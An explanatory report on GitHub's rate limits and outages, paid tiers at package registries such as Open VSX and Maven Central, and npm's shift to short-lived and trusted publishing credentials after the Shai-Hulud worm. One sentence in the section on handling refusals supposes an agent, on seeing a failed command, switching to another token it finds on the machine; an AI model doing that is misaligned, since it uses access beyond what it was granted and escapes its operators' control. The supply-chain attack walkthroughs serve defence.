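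GitHub had a severe case of this on 17 August. A new traffic peak overwhelmed the load balancers in one data centre, and logins failed across many services. In its August report, GitHub (2026) adds that a bug in client software sharply increased requests to an internal login service. Main Branch, a newsletter, traces the bug to the code editor VS Code and reports that traffic rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub recovered at 16:36 UTC, but Copilot's token service took until 21:02.

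GitHub has since started using retry limits and retry budgets between its own services. A retry budget caps retries as a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10 per cent, a program that makes 1,000 new requests can add at most 100 retries, so a failure increases its traffic by at most 10 per cent rather than tenfold.

### Windows, buckets and costs

The simplest rate limit is a fixed window, which counts a client's requests over a set period and then starts again from zero. GitHub's hourly limits work this way, and each response includes the reset time. The weakness of a fixed window is that a client allowed 5,000 requests an hour could send 10,000 in two minutes, half just before the reset and half just after. For this reason, when GitHub (2020) raised the allowance for some business apps to 15,000 an hour, it kept a second set of limits to stop an app from using its whole allowance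 in one minute.

A token bucket controls bursts more smoothly. Its "tokens" are unrelated to access tokens, so "permits" is a clearer word. Each request uses one permit, and the bucket refills at *r* permits per second up to a maximum of *B*. A client can therefore make at most *B* + *rt* requests in any *t* seconds.

Suppose a code host gives each account a bucket that holds up to 60 permits and gains one per second, and each request uses one. Ana opens a project in a tool that makes 20 requests at once, and she then reads for half a minute. The bucket drops to 40 and is full again 20 seconds later, so she never notices the limit.

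She then starts twenty agents on her account, each making a request every two seconds. Together they make ten requests a second, so the bucket loses nine permits a second and empties in about seven seconds. After that, the host refuses nine requests in ten, and each agent gets one answer every 20 seconds on average. Most of Ana's own requests fail too, because they use the same bucket.

If each agent had its own bucket, none would run out, because each would gain one permit a second and use only half of one. The host would then have to serve 36,000 requests an hour, whereas the shared bucket allows only 3,660 in the first hour.

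A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at once. With a cap of 100, a client whose requests take 0.2 seconds each can make 500 a second. If the service slows and each request takes two seconds, the same client can make only 50 a second. Unlike an hourly limit, a concurrency limit therefore reduces a client's maximum request rate when the service slows.

A request count also doesn't measure how much work each request causes. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, one request to its large-file service covers 100 files by default, so a signed-in client allowed 3,000 requests a minute can transfer 300,000 files a minute. A weighted limit accounts for this by counting requests that cause more work more heavily. On GitHub's main programming interface, most reads use one point and most changes use five. The limit is 900 points a minute, enough for 900 reads or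 180 changes.

The computing power each request uses matters even more for GraphQL, GitHub's other programming interface, where one query can fetch every comment on every issue in many repositories. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) describes a cap on the computing resources a single query can use. If a query exceeds the cap, the client gets partial results and an error. GitHub's *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025) describes a change that makes queries that time out also count against the hourly allowance. Without this rule, a client could keep sending queries too heavy to finish and never use up its allowance.

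### What GitHub allows

As of July 2026, GitHub documented these main limits for its REST interface, which programs use to read and change things on the site:

| Client | Requests per hour | What GitHub counts by |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-out user | 60 | Network address |
| Account, including its personal tokens and most apps acting for it | 5,000 | Account |
| App acting for a user, if an organisation on the Enterprise Cloud plan owns it | 15,000 | Account |
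| GitHub App acting for itself | 5,000 to 12,500, or 15,000 on Enterprise Cloud | Installation |
| Workflow using its temporary token | 1,000, or 15,000 on Enterprise Cloud | Repository |

A GitHub App is a program with its own identity, and an installation is its presence in one organisation or account. On ordinary plans, an installation's rate limit rises with the number of repositories and users. Some heavy users pay for extra capacity through their enterprise subscription.

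GitHub also allows no more than 100 requests in progress at once, 90 seconds of processor time per minute, and generally 500 requests that create content per hour. Teams of agents could easily reach the limit on creating content. If Ana's twenty agents each posted a comment every two minutes, they would attempt 600 an hour, although their total traffic would be far below 5,000 requests an hour.

Because the allowance is shared, an enterprise app with the higher limit can make 10,000 requests for Ana and leave her personal tokens with none, even though the app can still make 5,000 more. An agent using one of those tokens would then stop working because of a program Ana may have forgotten she authorised.

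GitHub's rate limits for signed-out users also apply outside its API. GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (May 2025) announced new limits on cloning repositories over HTTPS and downloading individual files, after an increase in scraping (automated bulk copying).

### Surges that the limits missed

On 22 December 2025, a spike in traffic, mainly to search, caused page loads and other requests from signed-out users to slow down or time out for about half an hour. GitHub then improved its limits on the affected pages, but a much larger surge got past its limits four months later.

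On 27 April 2026, up to 65 per cent of searches in some parts of the site failed or timed out. In a post the next day, Fedorov suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. In its April report, GitHub (2026) attributed the overload to scrapers whose traffic was designed to avoid its public rate limits. They used more than 600,000 network addresses and produced 30 per cent of the day's search traffic within four hours. Even a limit of 60 requests an hour per address would allow that many addresses to make 36 million requests an hour.

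Automated traffic disrupted GitHub again on 8 June. For about two hours, roughly 17 per cent of signed-out requests to the affected pages timed out, with a peak of about 34 per cent. Signed-in users were unaffected because GitHub serves signed-out traffic from a separate pool of machines. The rate limits had failed, but this separation contained the damage because it did not depend on recognising the scrapers.

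However, some workflows failed in both December and June because they downloaded software releases without signing in. A company can avoid sharing a rate limit with strangers by having its workflows sign in for these downloads wherever possible.

GitHub has also moved its rate limiting closer to the edge of its network. GitHub (2026) reports that by the end of June, a gateway was making about 97 per cent of the rate-limiting decisions for its APIs. The gateway can refuse a request before it occupies one of the servers that process requests. Refusing requests this way uses less server capacity, but the gateway still needs a rule to identify which traffic to limit.

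### When the limiter causes the outage

A mistake in a rate limiter can block far more people than any scraper can. On 15 September 2025, a faulty global limiter refused every Copilot request it handled for 25 minutes (GitHub, 2025).

The incident on 9 April 2026 lasted much longer. One installation reached its rate limit, and a bug applied that limit to all users of the Copilot coding agent. An update to client software had also tripled or quadrupled requests to an internal service, so the installation reached its limit sooner. Another bug kept the limit in force after it should have expired. About 84 per cent of requests for new agent sessions were delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. GitHub restored service by switching off the faulty mechanism and counting each installation's requests separately.

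Internal limits can cause similar problems. On 5 May, GitHub was starting more machines for workflows when it hit a limit on fetching their disk images. In its May report, GitHub (2026) explains that its software should have slowed down but did not treat the response code it received as a signal to wait. About 13.5 per cent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

Limits are also hard to set correctly during an emergency. On 6 August, GitHub had to raise internal limits because they were slowing its recovery from an overload. On 26 August, it introduced emergency limits to protect a struggling database, but set them slightly too high and had to adjust them by hand. It now plans an automatic circuit breaker that reduces incoming work when the database shows signs of stress. This would react faster than staff can, but it would need careful testing, given what happened in April.

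The record since then is mixed. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents in October, up from the two Oleksy reported for September. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History*, which copies entries from GitHub's status page, lists 25 for October and 14 for September. Its counts are higher because it includes many smaller problems.

GitHub fixed one of the October problems with a rate limit inside a service. On 23 October, a newly published security advisory generated so many tasks that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning about vulnerable packages, fell behind on ordinary updates. GitHub moved the advisory tasks into a separate stream with a fixed rate, so they could take as long as necessary without delaying other work.

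### Choosing what to count

Every limit needs a key, the thing whose requests the service adds together. A heavy client can usually find a way to split its traffic across several keys, while unrelated users may have to share one:

| Key | How a heavy client can split its traffic | Who may share one allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Use more addresses | Everyone in an office or behind one internet provider's address |
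| Account | Register more accounts | A person and all of that person's agents |
| Access token | Create more tokens | Every program with a copy of the token |
| App installation | Spread work over more installations | Everyone who uses the app in one organisation |
| Operator | Sign with another web address | All of the operator's customers |

It makes sense for GitHub to count requests from all of an account's personal tokens against one limit, because otherwise Ana could double her allowance by creating a second token. But the shared limit also lets one runaway agent use up her whole allowance. A host could keep the total at 5,000 requests and let her cap each agent's token at, for example, 1,000, so that she would still have requests left if one agent went wrong.

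Apps give organisations another way to separate agents from people. GitHub explains that an app's limit depends on whether it uses a user's token or its own installation token. An agent that runs as an app with an installation token uses the installation's allowance rather than Ana's. This suits a company's permanent agents better than one she starts on her laptop for an afternoon.

It would become practical to count requests by operator if agents signed them with Web Bot Auth. But if rate limits were based only on the operator, one careless customer could use up the allowance for everyone else on the same agent service.

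The scrapers in April had spread their traffic across addresses, but all their requests contained matching client information. A rate limit based on that information might have caught them until they changed it. GitHub's monitoring had not classed the increase as a risk, and staff discovered the scraping only while trying to restore the service. A service can use temporary limits like this in an emergency, but people or software must look for the pattern first.

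### What a client should do when refused

GitHub refuses a request over the limit with response code 403 or 429. Its instructions for clients are as follows:

1. If the response includes a "retry-after" time, wait that many seconds.
2. If the response says that no requests remain, wait until the stated reset time.
3. Otherwise, wait at least a minute. If the next attempt also exceeds one of the additional limits, wait exponentially longer each time, for example two minutes, then four, then eight.
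4. Stop after a set number of attempts and report an error.

GitHub warns that it may ban a program that keeps sending requests while over the limit. Clients can check how much of the hourly allowance remains, but not how close they are to the additional limits. A harness that runs many agents should therefore pace their requests from the start instead of waiting for GitHub to refuse them.

GitHub gives twenty agents on one account the same reset time, so they create a new burst if they all resume then. To avoid this, the harness can add a random delay to each agent's wait or put all their requests into one queue.

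The harness or command-line tool should also handle the waiting itself. If a language model receives only a message that a command failed, it may retry immediately and add to the overload, or switch to another token it finds on the machine.

Clients can follow these rules only if the service sends the right signals. On 10 June, a faulty configuration made GitHub reject about 9 per cent of API requests as though the users had logged out. Apps responded by repeatedly restarting the login process. That was a reasonable response to the code they received, but a code for a temporary fault would have signalled that they should wait.

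### Availability and slow intruders

Rate limits keep a service available by stopping one client from crowding out the others. They are much less useful against an intruder, who may need very few requests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked at roughly a thirtieth of the hourly rate that GitHub allows a single account. A thief with Ana's classic token would need only four commands to copy her employer's private repositories and a fifth to add malicious code.

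Rate limits hinder attacks that require many attempts, such as guessing passwords or searching public code for leaked secrets. But a patient attacker can stay below the limit, and one account limited to 5,000 requests an hour can still make 120,000 a day.

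## Open VSX and other public registries: limits on heavy users

Many package registries belong to non-profit organisations that rely on donated computing and a handful of staff. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can pay for more machines when traffic grows, but these organisations cannot afford the added cost of heavy users. Some registries have begun to limit or charge the companies that use them most.

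The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit in Brussels that supports open-source software, runs Open VSX. This public registry stores extensions for code editors, such as add-ons for writing Python. Microsoft has its own registry for its editor, VS Code, but the terms allow only Microsoft products to use it. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and other AI editors built on VS Code's open-source parts therefore get their extensions from Open VSX.

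### A side project with 600 million downloads a month

Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's executive director, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that Open VSX took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month, another year to pass 100 million, and about six more months to reach 600 million. When Open VSX failed in July 2025, companies that had never contacted the foundation called to say their products depended on the registry.

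In *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting*, the Eclipse Foundation estimates that one developer directing dozens of agents can put as much load on the registry as twenty or more ordinary users. The foundation gives no measurements to support this, so the estimate is better read as a description of a heavy user than as an average. Even so, if five developers in a hundred each caused twenty times the usual load, the total would almost double.

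The type of traffic the registry receives has also changed. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) gave a peak of more than 50 million requests a day in early March. Seven weeks later, *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) put the peak above 200 million, while the monthly download figure was still "more than 300 million". One-day peaks are a rough measure, but we would expect this pattern if programs were searching and checking for updates much more often than they installed anything.

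### Counting by customer

Open VSX used to apply one limit to everyone. The Eclipse Foundation's *Statement of Work*, which invited bids to build a replacement in 2025, planned a different hourly limit for each kind of client:

| Client | Planned limit |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | A default for each network address |
| Logged in, or using a publishing token | A higher default for each user |
| User or organisation in a tier, such as "Corporate" | The tier's limit |
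| User or organisation with an exception | A custom limit, with an optional expiry date |

If several limits matched a request, the most specific one would apply. Login pages would have no limit, so someone on a busy shared IP address could still sign in and get the higher allowance.

The plan also included a separate rate-limit token, which identifies whose allowance a request uses but cannot publish anything. A company could put this token on hundreds of build machines. Anyone who stole it could use up the company's allowance, but could not upload a malicious extension in its name.

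The foundation watched traffic before it changed any limits, and by June 2026 it was enforcing them. Thabang Mashologu, its chief marketing officer, told Open Source Security that the developer community had not complained. The lack of complaints is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a developer whose agent hits a limit may see only a failed installation and never learn the cause.

The foundation launched its paid service, the Managed Registry, on 21 April, with Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor as the first customers. They get support and a promise of 99.95 per cent availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the foundation misses the target, it owes them credits. Paying customers use the same servers as everyone else, so free users should benefit from improvements too.

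Fewer than about twenty companies and projects account for most of the use of Open VSX. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry, is asking companies to pay if they sustain more than three requests a second, or 10,800 an hour. Individual developers and open-source projects never pay, and a project that needs more than the free limit can ask to join an allow list.

Mashologu argued that anyone who sustains three requests a second is no longer an individual developer. That is probably true for editor extensions, which people install only occasionally. But twenty agents each making a request every six seconds would exceed that rate, and at a code package registry they might do so in an ordinary afternoon's work. A registry that copied this threshold would need to check how much traffic one person's agents produce there.

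### A few addresses, most of the traffic

Demand is similarly concentrated on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs the registry, has said that less than 1 per cent of network addresses account for 82 per cent of its use (*Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download*, 2026). If the share were exactly 1 per cent, the average address in this group would use the registry about 450 times as much as the average address outside it.

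These figures could overstate or understate how concentrated demand is, because IP addresses are a poor guide to identity. Fox said that 80 per cent of the traffic came from the three largest cloud providers, where customers often share addresses or change them every few minutes. *Beyond IPs* describes how Sonatype began by slowing down individual addresses and then found that whole organisations were flooding the registry.

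Maven Central now applies its limits to the combined traffic of an organisation, network or platform. Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits* explains that enforcement starts with the heaviest few per cent of users and that the thresholds will fall over time. The first blocks are short, but repeated overuse can lead to a block of up to 30 days. Sonatype has found that many organisations do nothing until the blocks become disruptive, perhaps because automatic retries hide the early ones. A small company that uses a shared cloud build service can also be blocked because of other customers' traffic.

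Figures in *Rate limiting*, from the free package database ecosyste.ms, suggest that much of the traffic from heavy users is repetition. The database's biggest users made nearly 3 million requests in three days, while about 30,000 new package versions appeared each day, or about 33 requests for every new version. If a user needed one request to learn about each version, about 97 per cent of the requests would have returned nothing new.

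The true share of repeated requests could be lower, because a user might need several requests for one version or might be copying the database for the first time. It is also unclear whether the 3 million requests came from each of these users or from all of them together. If ten users split the total evenly, each made 300,000, and up to 30 per cent of those could have concerned new versions, though most of the traffic would still have been repetition.

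Reasonably designed software can easily produce this pattern. For example, a security scanner that checks a million packages once a day makes 3 million requests in three days. Nearly all of them are for packages that have not changed, because the scanner cannot detect changes without requesting each package's data.

### Fewer requests without refusals

The scanner could skip most of these requests, without missing any new versions, if the service published a change feed that listed new versions as they appeared. With 1,000 entries per page, the scanner could read a day's changes in 30 requests and then look up 30,000 versions instead of a million packages, which would cut its traffic by 97 per cent.

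A client that needs to cover a whole registry is better off using bulk data. Maven Central offers an index of its contents as one large file with small updates, so a client can download the full file once and then only the updates. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, has had to limit downloads of the index too, presumably because some clients kept downloading the full file.

The usual remedy for repeated package downloads is a cache, which keeps a copy of anything a client has already downloaded. Caches suit packages because a published version normally never changes. A company can run a repository manager, a server that fetches each version from the public registry once and then supplies it to every machine in the company. Suppose the company runs 200 builds a day and each needs the same 500 packages. The builds would make 100,000 downloads a day from the public registry without a cache.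 A repository manager would reduce that to 500 on the first day and only a few after that, when a project starts using a new version.

A mirror can keep working when the original registry is down, but making it behave as clients expect is harder than copying the files. *Package Management RFCs* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that mirrors depend on specified behaviour, while some registries document only what their own service does. An undocumented change at the registry can then break every mirror. Companies can also host their own copy of Open VSX. Red Hat's *Chapter 16. Managing IDE extensions* recommends this for networks without internet access, with a selected set of extensions to reduce the risk of malware.

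However, a cache that holds a malicious package may keep supplying it after the registry removes it. The registry needs to notify caches of removals, and the caches need to check for them often.

### Fresh machines with empty caches

An ordinary cache is a folder on the machine that downloaded the files. That works on Ana's laptop, where the second installation reuses the files from the first. But many agents work in a container, a sealed environment that the harness or a cloud service creates for one task and then deletes. Deleting the container also deletes the cache, so the next agent starts with an empty one.

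Suppose twenty agents each need the same 500 packages. On one laptop, they can share a single set, but if each agent runs in a new container, they download 10,000 packages in total. Each retry in a clean container after a failed attempt adds another 500. Registry operators complained about "ephemeral container builds" in September 2025, LWN reported, and warned that AI agents were making the waste worse.

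The cache should sit outside the containers, so that each task can start in a fresh container without downloading everything again. Reusing one container would also save downloads, but it would lose the main benefit of a fresh one, which is that nothing a hijacked agent leaves behind can affect the next task. CoCalc describes a caching proxy that the development platform Gitpod places between its users' workspaces and Open VSX. The proxy keeps the files as workspaces are created and deleted. As with OpenAI's package mirror, agents should be able to read from the cache but not write to it, because otherwise one agent could plant a bad package for all the others.

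Makers of harnesses and build tools are in the best position to set up shared caches. Sonatype's *Free Isn't Free* attributes much of the excess traffic to tool defaults rather than bad intent. Few developers will configure a shared cache for a free service, but a harness maker could turn one on for all its customers at once.

### The registries organise

On 6 May 2026, registry operators announced the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, hosted by the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its members include the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the organisations behind PyPI, Maven Central, Open VSX, Rust's crates.io, RubyGems and PHP's Packagist. The opening letter, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), does not list GitHub, which owns npm.

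The group wants to find ways for registries to pay for themselves, run reliably and be open about their costs, but does not expect one approach to suit them all. According to the letter, registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. If the cost were $10 million, a million downloads would cost one dollar. Collecting such small sums from individual developers would cost more than it raised, so it makes sense to bill only the largest users.

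The most prominent response so far came in September, when OpenSSF's governing board said its members intended to join paid schemes as customers. The signatories included GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Woollacott, 2026, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*). OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) lists what steady funding could buy, including private connections for heavy users, better caching and faster responses to attacks. The pledge matters because some of these companies are probably among the heaviest users, but the registries still have to turn it into contracts.

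### Who should pay, and for what

Caching reduces the load on a registry's servers, but it would not solve Open VSX's funding problem. Milinkovich said the main new cost was security staff. The team grew from one person to eight in about a year, partly because large companies now depend on the extensions being safe. The cost of checking an extension for malware does not depend on how many people download it.

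This makes the request rate a slightly odd basis for pricing. A customer that installs a good cache makes fewer requests and may drop to a cheaper tier, but it benefits from the security checks as much as before. The foundation would then serve less traffic but pay nearly the same salaries. A fee based partly on the size of the customer's business would match these costs better, though it would be harder to measure and more open to dispute.

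Milinkovich argued for charging because many large companies find it easier to pay an invoice than to approve a donation, and they cut donations first when money is short. A contract also gives the registry a reason to plan for a customer's growth before that growth causes an outage.

Other registries may struggle to copy the arrangement. The Eclipse Foundation has more than a hundred staff, its own lawyers and a commercial subsidiary in Germany that negotiates the contracts. A registry with three employees has none of these. Relying on a few customers is also risky, because Open VSX's software is free and a large customer could leave and host its own copy.

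To charge heavy users, a registry also has to identify them. The 2025 plan for Open VSX called for hourly request counts for each address and allowed logs to be kept for up to a year. Records kept that long could reveal a lot about when a small company works and how fast it is growing. Totals for each paying customer would be enough for billing, so the registry could delete the rest much sooner.

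ecosyste.ms asks for less. Nesbitt (2025), who built its limits, allows anonymous clients 5,000 requests an hour and raises this to 15,000 if they include an email address. The system checks only that the text looks like an address, so a client can invent one. But lying gains only a threefold increase, and an honest client gains a chance to hear from the service before it gets blocked. For larger needs, users can get a key with its own limit, such as 500,000 an hour for a security tool that runs continuously.

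Small projects can run into limits even when nobody intends to charge them. Maven Central also restricts publishing, and projects written in Kotlin, a programming language related to Java, often publish an unusually large number of files per release. One developer pointed out that a bug in a common build tool nearly doubled the count. Fox replied that the limits should work without every such project having to request an exemption, since Sonatype did not want to process thousands of requests either. An allow list like the one at Open VSX also relies on requests and protects only the projects that know to make them, so the free limit has to be high enough that few projects need an exemption.

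## npm: replacing permanent publishing tokens

Rate limits do little to stop a thief who has a valid publishing token. In September 2025, a worm used stolen tokens to infect hundreds of packages on npm, which GitHub owns. GitHub has since been replacing npm's permanent tokens with credentials that expire quickly or need a maintainer's approval.

### How one stolen token infects the next package

The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, spread through install scripts. Suppose it had infected sort-messages, the package that Ana's agent downloads, and that Ana publishes three npm packages of her own. The infection would have continued like this:

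1. Ana's agent installs the infected version, and npm automatically runs its install script.
2. The script searches her machine for credentials, using a legitimate tool that companies use to find their own leaked secrets.
3. It uploads her GitHub tokens and cloud keys to a public repository.
4. It logs in to npm with her publishing token, adds itself to her three packages and publishes new versions of them.
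5. The same thing happens to everyone who installs one of those versions.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a cycle that continues without further work from the attacker, because the malware uses each victim's token to publish more compromised packages.

Suppose *n* machines install an infected version before npm removes it, a fraction *p* of them hold a working publishing token, and each token can publish *k* other packages. One infected package then leads to about *npk* more, so such a worm grows if *npk* is above one and dies out if it is below one. With 2,000 installs, one working token per 1,000 machines and three packages per token, each infected package leads to six more, and the fourth round alone would infect 1,296 packages. With one working token per 10,000 machines, *npk* is 0.6 and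 the worm dies out. These figures are invented, and real infections overlap, but a registry can stop a worm without eliminating every stolen token if it keeps *npk* below one.

CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages in the first wave, as did CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reported 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The 500 packages in the first two sources are probably versions, since the worm could publish several versions of each package.

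A second wave in November compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This version of the malware was programmed to destroy the files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen.

Removing the infected packages doesn't end the danger, because an attacker can also save some of the stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) points out.

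### Seven days, ninety days and two hours

GitHub first shortened the life of new npm tokens with write access. From October 2025, they expired after seven days by default, down from 30, and could last at most 90 days, whereas previously there was no limit. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) also announced that users would no longer be able to set up six-digit login codes, in favour of passkeys and security keys, which are harder to phish.

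Expiry does little against a worm that uses a token within minutes of finding it. It helps more with tokens forgotten in old files and tokens that an attacker has saved for later. A 90-day token stolen at a random point in its life has a one-in-three chance of still working 60 days later, while a seven-day token will have expired by then.

On 9 December 2025, npm revoked all its "classic" tokens, which never expired and gave broad access to the owner's account. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) describes what replaced them. A developer who logs in from the command line now gets a two-hour session, and publishing during that session requires 2FA. New packages also require 2FA by default, but existing packages kept their settings.

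Automated workflows could not use these sessions. Their owners could either create a token that skips 2FA and replace it at least every 90 days, or switch to trusted publishing.

### A credential made for one release

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, two months before the worm appeared. It relies on the build service to vouch for a workflow each time it runs.

Suppose Ana wants to use it for one of her packages, ticket-tools. In the package's settings on npm, she enters the repository's owner and name and the name of the workflow file, publish.yml. Each release then works as follows:

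1. Ana marks a new version in the repository, which starts publish.yml on GitHub's machines.
2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity statement. GitHub writes one for this run and signs it.
3. npm's command-line tool sends the statement to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It then compares the repository and workflow file with Ana's settings.
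5. If they match, the registry issues a credential that can publish only ticket-tools and expires within minutes.
6. The workflow publishes the new version and discards the credential.

A simplified identity statement might look like this:

```
{
  "issuer": "GitHub Actions",
  "audience": "npm:registry.npmjs.org",
  "repository": "ana/ticket-tools",
  "repository_id": "814203377",
  "workflow": "publish.yml",
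  "branch": "main",
  "expires": 1790000300
}
```

The "audience" field stops other services that receive the statement from using it at npm. The repository has both a name and a permanent number, and the difference between them became important in October 2026.

If Ana has deleted her old token for ticket-tools, a worm that searches her laptop will no longer find one. Ordinary tokens keep working alongside trusted publishing until the maintainer turns them off in a separate setting, so a maintainer who adds trusted publishing but leaves an old token on a build server gains very little.

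Malicious code inside the publishing job could request a short-lived credential and use it immediately, so npm's documentation goes too far when it says these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". npm's example workflow installs dependencies, builds the project, runs its tests and publishes it in a single job. A safer workflow would install, build and test in a job that cannot request an identity statement, then pass the finished package to a small publishing job.

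### When the attacker can change the workflow

Trusted publishing lets a repository's workflow publish a package without a permanent token. An attacker who can change that workflow can therefore publish without stealing a token.

On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a hijacked maintainer account to publish versions of more than 30 Red Hat npm packages containing a credential-stealing worm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker never touched it. npm's settings for GitHub specify a repository and a filename but not a branch, so a file with the right name on any branch could match.

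Maintainers can narrow this by naming a GitHub environment in an optional field in npm's settings. An environment is a set of conditions a job must meet before it runs, such as coming from the main branch or having a colleague's approval.

An attack on a smaller package in September went through the main branch. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest one on npm for about 36 minutes. Its malicious code ran when the user started the program rather than during installation, so turning off install scripts would not have stopped it.

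Both attacks produced packages with valid provenance, a signed public record of where and how a package was built. The ten malicious versions described in Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also had valid provenance. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated the September attack, explained that provenance shows "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The records are still useful after an attack because they identify the exact commit to investigate.

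### Holding a release for approval

With staged publishing, the workflow uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. npm made this generally available on 22 May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026).

A maintainer can combine staged publishing with trusted publishing by allowing the workflow to stage packages but not publish them. With this setup, the malicious version in the September attack would have waited in the queue, and the attacker would have needed both access to the repository and the maintainer's second proof. This is a considerable improvement, but CloudSEK suspects that the attacker got in through an infected developer machine, possibly the same one on which the maintainer would have approved the release.

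Since 3 September 2026, new trusted publishing configurations can stage packages by default, but maintainers have to opt in to direct publishing. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can approve a staged package only after npm has scanned it for malware. A package can now have several configurations, and npm accepts a workflow that matches any of them. If a forgotten configuration allows direct publishing, a workflow that matches it can therefore publish without a maintainer's approval, even if all the others allow only staging.

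Trusted publishing configurations created before 20 May 2026 still publish directly unless their owners replace them, so the packages that adopted trusted publishing earliest may now have weaker protection than later adopters.

### Closing the ways around 2FA

Until the summer of 2026, a thief could use a stolen token that skipped 2FA to publish, create more tokens or add a new maintainer to a package. The 90-day limit gave little protection, because the thief could replace the token before it expired.

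In July and August, npm stopped granular access tokens that bypass 2FA from creating or deleting tokens, changing maintainers or editing trusted publishing settings. A person must now complete a 2FA check to make these changes. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target date for also stopping these tokens from publishing directly. They will still be able to read private packages and stage new versions.

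Login sessions had a similar weakness. Anyone with a logged-in npm session could change the account's email address, remove 2FA and issue tokens without a new check, according to *Require 2FA confirmation to change email, issue token, alter 2FA methods*, a forum post about the compromise of the popular package axios. They could use a two-hour session to create a token that lasted for months.

npm has responded to this kind of takeover with a delay. Since June 2026, an account responsible for the most widely used packages becomes read-only for 72 hours after it changes its email address or uses a recovery code, a backup code for people who have lost their second proof. npm sends an alert to the old address. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) explains that attackers had been changing the email address, creating a token and then publishing malware.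 In September, GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) extended the hold after a recovery-code login to every account, but did not mention email changes on ordinary accounts.

Some developers think 72 hours is too short. In InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), one commenter argues that maintainers travel and fall ill, and that attackers choose Fridays because nobody is watching. A longer hold would catch more of these cases, but it would also lock out honest maintainers who had lost a phone, perhaps when they needed to release an urgent security fix.

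The value of a stolen credential has fallen at each step:

| What the thief steals | What the thief can do on npm | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token, before December 2025 | Use the owner's account broadly, including publishing | Until someone cancels it |
| Token that skips 2FA, before the summer of 2026 | Publish the packages in its scope, create tokens and add maintainers | 90 days at most, but the thief could create another |
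| The same token, late 2026 | Publish the packages in its scope | 90 days at most |
| The same token, planned for January 2027 | Stage versions and read private packages | 90 days at most |
| Trusted publishing credential | Publish one package | Minutes |
| Trusted publishing credential that can only stage | Put one package in the queue | Minutes |

The 90-day limit covers tokens created since October 2025. The change planned for January matters most against the worm, because a token that can only stage a package would not start another round of infections by itself. *p* would then count only machines from which malware could publish without a person's approval. Even then, an attacker with push access to a repository could still publish its package if the package uses direct trusted publishing.

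### Reclaimed repository names

In October 2026, the security company Bloom disclosed that anyone could have taken over more than 1,500 npm packages without stealing a credential. The packages' trusted publishing settings pointed to GitHub repository names that anyone could register.

Suppose Ana had set up trusted publishing for ana/ticket-tools, then renamed her GitHub account before publishing anything that way. An attacker could register her old name, create a repository called ticket-tools and add a publish.yml file. GitHub would truthfully sign a statement that the workflow came from ana/ticket-tools, and npm would accept it.

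GitHub's statement also contained the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner, which would have revealed the change. npm ignored them until a configuration had published successfully once, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). npm doesn't check a new configuration when the maintainer saves it, so it had only the name the maintainer had typed. For CircleCI, another build service, npm asks maintainers for permanent identifiers from the start.

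Bloom's count excludes popular repositories whose names GitHub already protects from reuse. Most of the exposed packages were small. Together they had just over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). However, a worm can reach a popular package through a single installation on the machine of someone who maintains one.

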